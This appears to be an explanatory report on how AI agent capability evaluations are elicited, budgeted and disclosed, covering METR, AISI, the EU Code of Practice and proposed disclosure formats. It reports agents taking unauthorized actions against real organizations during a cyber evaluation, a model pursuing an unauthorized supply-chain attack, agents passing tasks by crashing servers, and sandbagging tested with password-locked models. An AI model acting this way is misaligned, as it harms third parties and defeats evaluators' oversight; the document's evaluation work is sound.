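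The agent may also have known the right attack but run out of tokens because it checked every step so carefully. This is a tradeoff, because telling it to check less would help here but cause mistakes on other tasks. The evaluators can either patch the problem whenever it appears, as they would a spurious failure, or look for a reasonable fix on the development set and accept the failures that remain. The time limit that would have gotten Kimi K3 past its stuck image editor is probably a tradeoff too.

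The choice of remedy affects the score. Suppose the agent succeeds in 40 of 100 test runs and fails 15 of the others for spurious reasons. Counting those 15 as successes gives a score of 55%, but an agent that stopped to ask permission might have failed later anyway. If the 15 are rerun and succeed as often as the other 85 runs did, the score is 47%, which is a better estimate. Helping the agent past the obstacle is also a live intervention, like a hint in a Pokémon game. It is legitimate here, but the evaluators should say how many runs needed it.

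METR deliberately favors high scores in its rules. Evaluators may exclude or redo faulty runs, but METR regards a significantly lower score afterward as evidence of gaming. Evaluators may alter and rerun a task that looks too easy only if they find a clear bug, or if new attempts by people show that the task has become significantly easier.

METR described its recommendations as informed guesses. It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as expected. Evaluators can also easily misclassify a failure. METR's examples of real limitations include trouble using information from earlier in a run. GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked like it had this limitation on ARC-AGI-3, but its score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two memory settings.

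### METR's harnesses against Claude Code and Codex

METR still uses separate development and test sets. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff choose a harness and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run each task in a larger test set six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. They check whether the model cheated or needed more tokens, and several people review the suspicious runs. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

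METR reports the result as a *time horizon*. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, which describes how difficult the tasks are in human expert time, not how long the model worked.

Many readers suspected that METR was underestimating models by using its own fairly plain harnesses, the ReAct loop and Triframe. Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals before the harness carries out the best one. In February, METR (2026) compared them with the model makers' products:

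| Model | METR's harness | Maker's harness | How often the maker's harness came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% of resamples |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% of resamples |

The last column comes from a *bootstrap*, which recalculates the result many times from random resamples of the data. For Opus 4.5, neither harness had an advantage. For GPT-5, Triframe had the longer time horizon in about 85% of the resamples. This is weak evidence that Codex was worse, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

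METR reasonably concluded that the makers' harnesses make no huge difference, but its experiment could have missed a moderate one. Time horizon estimates are imprecise. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Using the same tasks for both harnesses makes the comparison more precise than that, but probably not precise enough to detect a 20% improvement.

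The comparison may also have slightly favored METR's own harnesses. METR ran Opus in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, the pairings that preliminary results suggested were better, while each model had only one harness from its maker. METR also ran Claude Code and Codex with few changes. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended a run by offering to do more for a user who wasn't there. METR's guidelines would class at least some of that behavior as spurious, and METR thinks extra prompting might have helped moderately.

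The lack of human correction seems to explain the result better than a shortage of tokens. People normally use these products interactively and correct them as they go, while METR's agents worked alone. When METR raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

### The UK institute's protocol and measurements

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, standardized its own methods in July 2025. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for its researchers. They establish a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do, run a pilot study, and record the methods that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them. The checklist also covers fixing glaring failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every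 prompting technique that might improve performance.

AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training. It also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in their skill at building a harness, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A teenager and a military intelligence agency would get different results from the same model, so the elicitation gap depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent.

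AISI's more recent experiments mostly concern one part of elicitation, the token budget. In March 2026 it worked with Irregular, which also evaluates models' hacking abilities. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60.

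The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's illustration, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern for seven models in longer simulated attacks, with no sign of a plateau.

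In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed how much this affects time horizons. These are 80% horizons, so they demand more reliability than METR's 50% figures:

| Model | With 2.5 million tokens | With 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The best models at the time | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

In May, AISI said that the longest task in this set would take a person 12 hours, so unless it has since added longer ones, the 14-hour estimate is beyond anything the models attempted and should be read with some caution. Even so, the increase is much too large to dismiss. Progress in AI also looks faster with the larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

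METR found that four times as many tokens made almost no difference, which seems to conflict with AISI's results. But METR started from 8 million tokens, more than three times AISI's lower budget, and tested one model on a broader set of software tasks. AISI also found that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether an attack succeeds. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

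A larger budget gives the model no human knowledge of the tasks, unlike a hint or a task-specific tool, but using it still depends partly on human design. AISI had to supply a tool that compressed the history so that the models could continue for so long, and it says it can't precisely separate the harness's effect from the model's.

### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply, must test for serious risks using "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" (the text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page). This is meant to keep tests from underestimating a model's abilities or missing deliberate underperformance (*sandbagging*). The listed methods include changing the harness, tools, prompts and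 computing budget, and training the model further.

The Code then requires evaluators to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and to match how the model is expected to be used, including comparable harnesses and tools. A company worried that professional criminals might use its model for cyberattacks would have to match the engineering those criminals could do. If the company also plans to sell the model inside a coding product, testing it with a bare command line wouldn't be enough.

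Evaluating a model for expected use can require much less elicitation than evaluating it for misuse. For its 2025 *Research Update*, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a basic harness and spent a few hours improving its instructions. The model's code passed the tests in 38% of runs on real software tasks. METR considered this set-up realistic, but did not treat the result as an upper bound on what an agent could do.

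The Code also calls for evaluation teams to have enough staff and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the score, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. METR takes one or two weeks to measure a time horizon, which would fit within that period, but a company usually has to test for several dangers.

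The meaning of "state of the art" changes over time, which suits a field where a sensible token limit can become much too low within a year. The standard is also hard to enforce, because the Code doesn't specify a score, budget or test that would prove a company had done enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the requirement with what eight companies had reported. It could identify practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests, but not how well the companies used them.

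### Misuse and autonomous action

A generous test measures what people and a model can do together. That is the right measure for misuse, which involves a person, but it doesn't show that the model would do the same thing alone.

Harmful advice and harmful autonomous action need separate tests. METR (2024) warned that its protocol for autonomous capabilities would not catch a model whose advice helps someone create an engineered pandemic. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used the time horizon to help judge whether AI might automate AI research or keep copies of itself running outside human control.

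Suppose evaluators give a model 100 hacking tasks and get these results:

| Who does the work | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Model in a minimal harness | 20 |
| Model in a well-built general harness, with no help on particular tasks | 45 |
| Security expert working with that agent | 70 |
| Security expert alone | 60 |
| Novice alone | 5 |

An expert who misuses the model can complete 70 tasks, compared with 60 without it. A novice who can download the harness and press "start" goes from 5 tasks to at least 45. The model therefore helps the novice much more, even though the expert completes more tasks with it.

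For autonomous action, the relevant result is 45. The 70 includes decisions an expert made during the runs, which a model acting alone wouldn't have. The 20 is too low because a company would probably deploy the model in a good harness, and a capable model might improve its own. Evaluators testing for autonomy should therefore provide ample general tools and tokens, but leave out task-specific hints and rescues.

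A low score is reassuring only if the model had a lot of help during the test. If the expert and the agent together had solved just two tasks, the model alone would probably be harmless too, unless it could get much more time or computing power than the evaluators allowed. A high score is most worrying when the model had little help. If a model solves 70 tasks in a minimal harness, it can do at least that much by itself, and so can a user working with it. A report that gives only the joint score leaves unclear how dangerous the model is on its own, and one that gives only the minimal score can miss both that danger and the danger from people using the model.

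A model's ability also doesn't show what it would do without instructions. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unauthorized software supply-chain attack. Incidents like this are evidence about a model's inclinations, which evaluators can't learn from the share of assigned tasks it completes.

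### How much effort is enough

Evaluators can't try every prompt and harness, so they need a rule for stopping. METR's 2024 guidelines require them to fix every spurious failure on the development set. They must then address all the major types of failure or, if new ones keep appearing, at least the five most important causes. They also sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR doesn't expect them to rule out that another team might find one by trying a hundred strategies.

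METR also suggests testing the elicitation procedure on a *password-locked* model, which has been trained to perform badly unless it is given a secret password. Evaluators run the full procedure without the password. If their score falls well short of what the unlocked model can do, their elicitation could miss hidden ability in other models. Recovering the ability is encouraging, but another model's abilities might be hidden in a way that is harder to undo.

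AISI looks for a plateau in performance by raising the token budget and checking whether the model starts to solve harder tasks. If it does, the score at the smaller budget is only a lower bound. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", based on the point where extra tokens stop helping the model solve harder tasks.

A plateau can be misleading, though. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model may fail to benefit from more computing power because it has reached its limit, or because the evaluation prevents it from using that power well. An agent that forgets its reasoning after every move could use millions more tokens rediscovering the same facts. Evaluators should therefore change the harness as well as the budget before they conclude that a model can do no more.

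Irregular has proposed measuring *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 20 runs with a $2 limit produce one success, 20 with a $10 limit produce eight, and 20 with a $40 limit produce ten. If every run uses its full budget, each success costs $40, $25 and $80 respectively. The $10 limit has the lowest cost per success, and would be a good guide to what a criminal with little money might do. But the $40 limit reveals more of what the model can do, and a government could easily afford it.

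AISI has also released optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves money on repeated runs, but a precise estimate from a poor harness is still too low.

METR suggests having another team try to beat the first team's score, which is probably the most convincing check. In the hacking example, if a second team works on the development tasks for two weeks and only raises the agent's unassisted test score from 45 to 47, the first team probably did a good job. If the second team reaches 70, a company that relied on the 45 has underestimated its model, even if the first team followed the checklist carefully.

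## Measuring and reporting the human effort behind a score

If one team works for two weeks and beats another team's score, readers can't judge the improvement without knowing how long the other team worked. Published scores rarely include that information. Evaluators could report hours worked, variants tried, length of instructions, number of interventions or money spent, but each of these measures leaves out something important.

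### Five ways to count effort

Hours of design and tuning are the most direct measure of human effort, but they don't show how well people used the time. According to *Every benchmark is broken*, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Benchmarks as Software* nevertheless found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks.

The number of variants tried helps a reader estimate how much of a score came from selecting a variant that did well by chance. But this number counts a reworded sentence the same as a new planning system. *PromptHive* (2024) logged ten teaching experts as they wrote prompts for math hints. On average they ran prompts 30 times and saved 10 versions, but one reached a final textbook-level prompt after a single iteration and two others took 17. The log doesn't show how much thought each expert put in between versions.

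Prompt length is easy to measure, but it may be a poor guide to how much a prompt helps an agent solve tasks. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 52% of deployed agents had prompts under 500 tokens, while some had more than 10,000. The long prompts mostly belonged to customer-facing agents that needed many safeguards, so the extra length may not have helped with solving tasks. A short instruction can help, as with STeP's one-line rule for finding a Reddit profile.

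Trying instructions on other tasks is a better test of whether they are task-specific. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) did this with prompts that software had each tuned for one of five tasks. The prompts raised scores by an average of 7.1 points on the task they were tuned for and lowered them by 0.3 on the others. Counting human hours would have missed nearly all of this preparation because software did the tuning.

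The number of interventions per task shows how often people helped during the run, but not how much each intervention helped. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) instead proposes dividing total human attention by the number of software changes people accept. Attention includes clarifying the request, reviewing the work and handling exceptions. The paper also warns against treating tokens as human hours.

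A dollar figure can combine labor and computing, but the amount paid may be much less than the work was worth. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) opened two hacking contests to AI teams, which ranked in the top 5% of 400 teams in one and the top 10% of 8,000 in the other. The bounties totaled $7,500, a cheap way for the organizers to elicit strong performance, but that total doesn't include the time of entrants who won nothing.

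### The few studies that logged hours

*The Prompt Report* (2024) contains one of the most detailed records of a developer's effort. An expert prompt writer, also the report's lead author, tried to get a model to recognize forum posts that expressed "entrapment", a feeling of having no way out that helps predict suicide risk. The expert had 121 labeled posts for development, and another 100 were set aside for testing.

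The work took 47 recorded steps and about 20 hours. The report measures the model's success with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of relevant posts it found. The score began at 0 because the model didn't reply in a usable form. The first working prompt reached 0.40, ten examples raised that to 0.45, and the best prompt reached 0.53. Many other changes lowered the score.

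One of the most valuable changes was accidentally pasting a background email into the prompt twice. When the expert removed the second copy, the best score fell from 0.53 to 0.45. DSPy, an automatic optimizer, then produced a prompt that did much better on the test posts than the expert's prompts. The 20 hours therefore show how long one person worked, not how much work the result required. The study also dates from 2024 and concerns a single prompt, not an agent.

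*LLM-Powered Workflow Optimization for Multidisciplinary Software Development* (2026) reports human hours for a system that generates software interfaces for vehicles. When engineers did one of the automated steps themselves, F1 rose from 93.7% to 97.2%, but they needed 2.5 more hours per interface, or 480 more hours for all 192. They spent those hours on the task itself rather than on designing a harness.

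No published study seems to record the hours engineers spent on a current agent's harness and show how the score changed as those hours increased. METR reported spending a "few hours" working on instructions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is more than most evaluators disclose about their effort.

Evaluators who didn't keep timesheets could at least publish how long they had access to the model and how many people worked on the evaluation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build their own harnesses or rerun failed tests. So if a team reports that it had ten days, readers can suspect that a low score reflects shallow elicitation.

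### A curve of score against hours

An evaluator who logs engineering hours can plot the score against them. Engineers work on the harness using practice tasks, and the evaluator saves a copy of it after, say, 0, 10, 50 and 200 hours. When the engineers finish, the evaluator runs all four copies on held-out tasks.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define such a curve for tuning in general:

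θ(B) = expected score on a new task after tuning with budget B

The expectation averages over luck in the tuning and in the choice of practice tasks, so it describes what a developer should expect from a budget of B rather than the score of one version that happened to do well. To estimate scores after tuning, the paper's method keeps a shortlist of tuned versions and repeatedly splits a fresh set of tasks in two. One part sets each version's weight, and the other supplies the score. In tests with eleven open-weight models, the winner's original score could be too optimistic, and reporting it could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. The method takes the shortlist as given, so it doesn't measure what another engineer would have achieved in the same time.

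Researchers have drawn curves like this for automatic tuning. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives results for GEPA, a program that improves prompts, on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA. GEPA scored 0.40 with 600 model calls, 0.53 with 2,400 and 0.57 with 16,700, so the first 1,800 extra calls added 13 points and the next 14,300 added four.

Human engineering may well have similar diminishing returns. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that success rises more and more slowly as a harness becomes more complex, but does not measure this.

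Curves make it possible to compare models at equal effort. Here is an invented example:

| Hours of tuning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 48% |
| 10 | 54% | 55% |
| 50 | 62% | 58% |
| 200 | 65% | 59% |

B is better for a customer who will do no tuning, and A is better for one who can spend 50 hours on it. If A's developer spends 200 hours tuning A and compares it with an untuned B, A appears to lead by 17 points. When both are tuned for 200 hours, A leads by six.

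This kind of reversal is a known problem in machine learning. *Show Your Work* (2019) recommended reporting the expected best score for each number of settings tried. According to *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), one of the earlier paper's main findings was that a researcher may prefer a smaller model with a small tuning budget and a bigger model with a large one.

Human effort is harder to equalize than compute. An engineer who tunes one model first will bring what they learned to the second. The evaluator should therefore use several engineers, randomly assign which model each one tunes first, and start both models in the same harness. The evaluator also has to choose what to equalize. *Articulation Upper Bounds* gave GEPA and its own method the same number of calls on HotpotQA, but GEPA generated about 70 million characters of candidate text, compared with 46 million for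 its own method.

### Spreading the design cost over many tasks

The effort cost of a harness depends on how often people use it:

cost per solved task = D / N + R

D is the cost of designing the harness, N is the number of tasks it solves over its lifetime, and R is the running cost per solved task. R includes failed attempts and any human help during the runs.

Suppose an engineer spends 400 hours on a harness at $100 an hour, so the design cost D is $40,000. This adds $400 to the cost of each solved task if the harness solves 100 tasks, but only $0.40 if it solves 100,000.

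Suppose also that each attempt costs $3. The model solves 40% of tasks in a minimal harness and 60% in the engineered one, so R falls from $7.50 to $5. The company saves $2.50 per solved task and recovers the $40,000 after 16,000 solved tasks. It would break even sooner if employees had to complete the tasks the agent failed. At $50 for each failed task, the average cost per attempted task would fall from $33 to $23, and the company would recover the $40,000 after 4,000 attempted tasks.

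A harness that raises a model's score can also raise its running cost. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 100 software repairs in three harnesses. Moving from the minimal harness to one with summaries, self-checks and error recovery raised GPT-5.4's score from 55.0% to 63.5% and cut its cost per solved task by about 42%. The same change raised GLM-5.1's score more, from 52.5% to 65.5%, but increased its cost per solved task by about 37%.

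D should include model calls during tuning, and N should reflect how long the harness will last. If a website changes every six months and breaks the harness's rules, the company has to pay for repairs or accept a smaller N. Human help during the runs doesn't get cheaper per run as volume grows. The 2.5 hours that engineers spent on each vehicle interface would cost $250 at $100 an hour, whether the company made ten interfaces or ten thousand.

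### Sensible in a product, misleading in a test

A company that serves 100,000 similar requests should be glad to pay for a harness that adds $0.40 to each, whether the model or the engineer contributed more to the result.

An evaluator testing the model needs to exclude the engineer's contribution. If people spend 400 hours on 100 tasks, they spend four hours per task, which may be enough to do the tasks themselves. Zhang and colleagues used 100 software repairs. According to the benchmark's difficulty labels, a person would need under 15 minutes each for 39 of them, up to an hour each for 52 and up to four hours each for eight. A programmer could therefore fix those 99 in at most about 94 hours. An engineer who spent 400 hours on the tasks could have put most of the solutions into the harness.

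The harness would be less suspect if the engineer had never seen the scored tasks, but its score would still measure the model together with 400 hours of the engineer's work. A company can honestly report that score in a sales brochure, but it can mislead readers when used to rank models.

### Discounting built-in knowledge

The hours an engineer spends don't measure how much knowledge the engineer gave the model. Typing an answer into a prompt takes seconds, and a month of failed experiments may add nothing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet tried to measure that knowledge directly.

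The measure starts with S, the shortest program that does a task well enough. H(S) is its length in bits, and H(S | X) is the number of bits still needed to produce S when X is already available. From these, Chollet defines three quantities:

- Priors, P = [H(S) − H(S | the starting system)] / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the system already contains.
- Experience, E, is the relevant new information the system receives at each step of practice, added up and divided by H(S).
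- Generalization difficulty, G = H(S | the starting system and the simplest program that does best in practice) / H(S). This is the share of the solution that neither of them supplies.

For one task and one course of practice, the system's intelligence is then

skill × G / (P + E)

The full measure averages over tasks, weighting each by its importance. It also accounts for how likely each course of practice is, so a system that learns a task only some of the time gets less credit.

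Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and two agents end up equally skilled, so an ordinary benchmark would score them the same. Engineers built 800 bits of the solution into the first agent, practice supplied 100, and the agent worked out the other 100. Its skill is multiplied by 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.11. The second agent started with 200 bits, got 200 from practice and worked out 600, so its skill is multiplied by 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.2), or 1.5. The second agent therefore rates more than 13 times as high as the first.

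Nobody can calculate this for a real agent, because there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task. The measure also doesn't separate what the engineer supplied from what the model learned in training. If the system is the whole agent, a fact counts as a prior whether it came from the harness or the training data.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. This objection matters less for reporting scores, since an evaluator can discount built-in knowledge without calling the result intelligence. Evaluators can also use Chollet's practical advice without the mathematics. A test should list the prior knowledge it assumes, and evaluators shouldn't use it to compare systems that start with more knowledge than that.

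### Translating a gain into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, approached the problem from the other side. They asked how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Their *compute-equivalent gain* takes four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
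2. Add the improvement, such as a new tool or prompt, and measure again.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that would reach the second score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer was a small model that its developers had trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The tools therefore improved its results on those benchmarks by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Asking a model to reason step by step was equivalent to more than a 9-fold increase on many benchmarks, and using an early coding agent was equivalent to more than a 10-fold increase on short programming problems.

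If training a model cost $50 million, the paper's estimate for GPT-4, a harness with a gain of 5 would match a $250 million training run. The 400-hour harness would cost far less, at $40,000, but it may help with only one kind of task, while more training tends to improve a model at almost everything. The gain can also vary enormously with the choice of benchmark. Training a model on human feedback gave a gain of over 3,900 for following instructions and no gain on many other language tests.

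Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and don't place high confidence in any single estimate. They counted the computation each improvement required but not the human labor. Their unit measures how much an improvement achieved but not how much work people put into it, so an evaluator would also need to publish the hours they worked.

### The Harness Card

Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2026 that every agent benchmark submission include a *Harness Card*. It has seven parts:

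| Part | What developers would publish |
|---|---|
| Execution | Software environment, file and network access, step and time limits |
| Tools | The tools, their descriptions and how the harness reports errors |
| Context | Input limit, summaries, retrieval and memory |
| Scheduling | The agent's loop, retries, delegation and stopping rules |
| Observability | What the harness logs and whether others can audit it |
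| Verification | Output checks, self-checking and tests |
| Governance | Permissions and the points where a person must approve |

The paper fills in a card for its own most elaborate harness. The entries include limits of 50 steps per run, 120 seconds per step, 32,000 tokens shown to the model, and three attempts at a failed tool call.

Such details can explain a surprising score. *Benchmarks as Software* found that replacing Codex with another harness lowered an OpenAI model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, so the drop was mostly due to the slower harness running out of time. Readers who didn't know the limits might have concluded that the harness made the model worse at the tasks.

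Along with the card, developers would either test all the models in one named harness or test at least two models in each of at least two harnesses. In the paper's experiment, changing the harness moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5. Zhang and colleagues chose models for their similar coding scores, so the experiment shows why disclosure matters when models are closely matched, rather than in general.

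Even a complete card describes only the harness, with no field for design hours, the number of variants tried, or whether the engineers had seen the tasks. Two developers could submit identical cards even if one had worked on the harness for ten hours and the other for a thousand.

A small developer could reasonably publish the card without the crossed tests, which can be expensive. Developers already know their own settings and can write them down in an afternoon. The paper's nine combinations of model and harness cost $215.79 to run, but large benchmarks cost far more. ARC Prize spent $43,430 running GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort in two harnesses, so adding a second model at the same price would bring the total to nearly $87,000.

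Trade secrecy is a stronger objection, because a company may have spent months on a prompt or a method of summarizing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies compete on their harnesses. Most of the card can still be public, since competitors learn little from time limits and retry counts. If a company won't publish its prompt, it can state the prompt's length and whether anyone wrote it with the test tasks in mind, and let an independent evaluator check those statements.

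### What outsiders find in run records

A developer can leave help out of a disclosure, by accident or on purpose. Published transcripts give other people a chance to find it.

SWE-bench's public repository holds records of leaderboard runs. After people discovered that agents could look up the fix in a project's later history, they could check those records to see how much this had affected the results. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had been online. The benchmark's documentation hadn't made clear which setting was preferred.

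CAISI reviewed its own transcripts and found that someone had accidentally left the solution to a Cybench challenge in a configuration file, where agents found it. Anyone who saw only the score would have credited the model with solving the challenge. But most of what the review found was the models' own doing. For example, on CVE-Bench, an internal set of hacking tasks, at least 4.8% of the logged runs succeeded by crashing the server instead of exploiting the specified weakness.

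CAISI has several AI models review each transcript. Each reviewer model gives a confidence from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages by number so that a person can check them quickly. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5. It began with reviewers that flagged too much, then had people remove the false alarms. The reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution, because they could then recognize an unintended one.

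Records can also reveal mistakes that make agents look worse. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 models on the 50 airline tasks of τ-Bench, a customer-service test. They found flaws in 25 tasks, such as a reference answer that broke the airline's own policy. Agents were scored on how often they succeeded five times out of five, and removing the flawed tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

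The score doubled mostly because removing the flawed tasks halved the denominator. An average of 20.8% on 50 tasks is about 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is 10, because the agents had almost never passed the flawed tasks consistently. Kirgis and colleagues had also started their search with tasks that agents nearly always failed. But they checked each task by hand, and another team had independently found many of the same faults, so the original score was clearly too low.

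They expect developers to object that publishing transcripts would leak test answers, trade secrets or private data, so they recommend removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative sample of tasks, or at least the settings and the method of review. Reviewing long transcripts also costs money, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that it is cheaper than running more tests, because a reviewer reads a transcript only a few times while the agent reprocesses its growing history at every step.

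Transcripts can miss human effort. Transcripts from the Terminal-Bench agent with encrypted answers might show only that it produced the right answer surprisingly quickly, and no transcript of a final run records the tuning that came before. Suwannik disclosed some such tuning, explaining that the published prompts were final versions and listing several changes made after early experiments.

### A sample disclosure

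A useful disclosure would combine the main settings from the Harness Card with the hours, variants and interventions the card omits. The disclosure below is for an invented software agent and uses the costs from the earlier example. It reports the score with a minimal harness beside the main result, so readers can see how much the engineering added. It also gives the score on the practice tasks, which is 11 points higher than on the held-out ones.

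| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 60% of 200 held-out software repairs (120 solved), standard error 3.5 points |
| Same model in a minimal harness | 40% of the same tasks (80 solved) |
| Score on practice tasks | 71% of 100 |
| Model | Example Model 3, version of October 1, high reasoning effort |
| Harness | Version 34; code public, system prompt available to independent evaluators |
| Tools and access | Command shell and file editor; no internet |
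| Limits | 100 steps, two hours and $5 per task |
| Memory | Keeps the model's reasoning; summarizes the history at 150,000 tokens |
| Retries and checks | Up to three retries for connection errors; the agent can run the project's visible tests |
| Design time | 400 hours by two engineers over eight weeks, from timesheets |
| Variants tried | 34, all scored on the practice tasks; engineers chose the last one before running any held-out task |
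| Knowledge of the tasks | Engineers read 150 failed practice runs; they never saw the held-out tasks |
| Task-specific instruction | 220 of the prompt's 900 words concern software repair; none concern a particular task |
| Help during scored runs | One restart after a server failure; no hints, approvals or repairs |
| Selection of results | One run per task; no completed runs discarded |
| Design cost | $40,000 for labor and $10,200 for model use during tuning |
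| Running cost | $600 in total, or $5.00 per solved task; $7.50 in the minimal harness |
| Design cost per solved test task | $418 |
| Run records | All 400 scored transcripts, including the minimal-harness runs; passwords removed |
| Review | Two AI reviewers read every transcript; a person checked all 23 flagged runs and found no leaked solutions |
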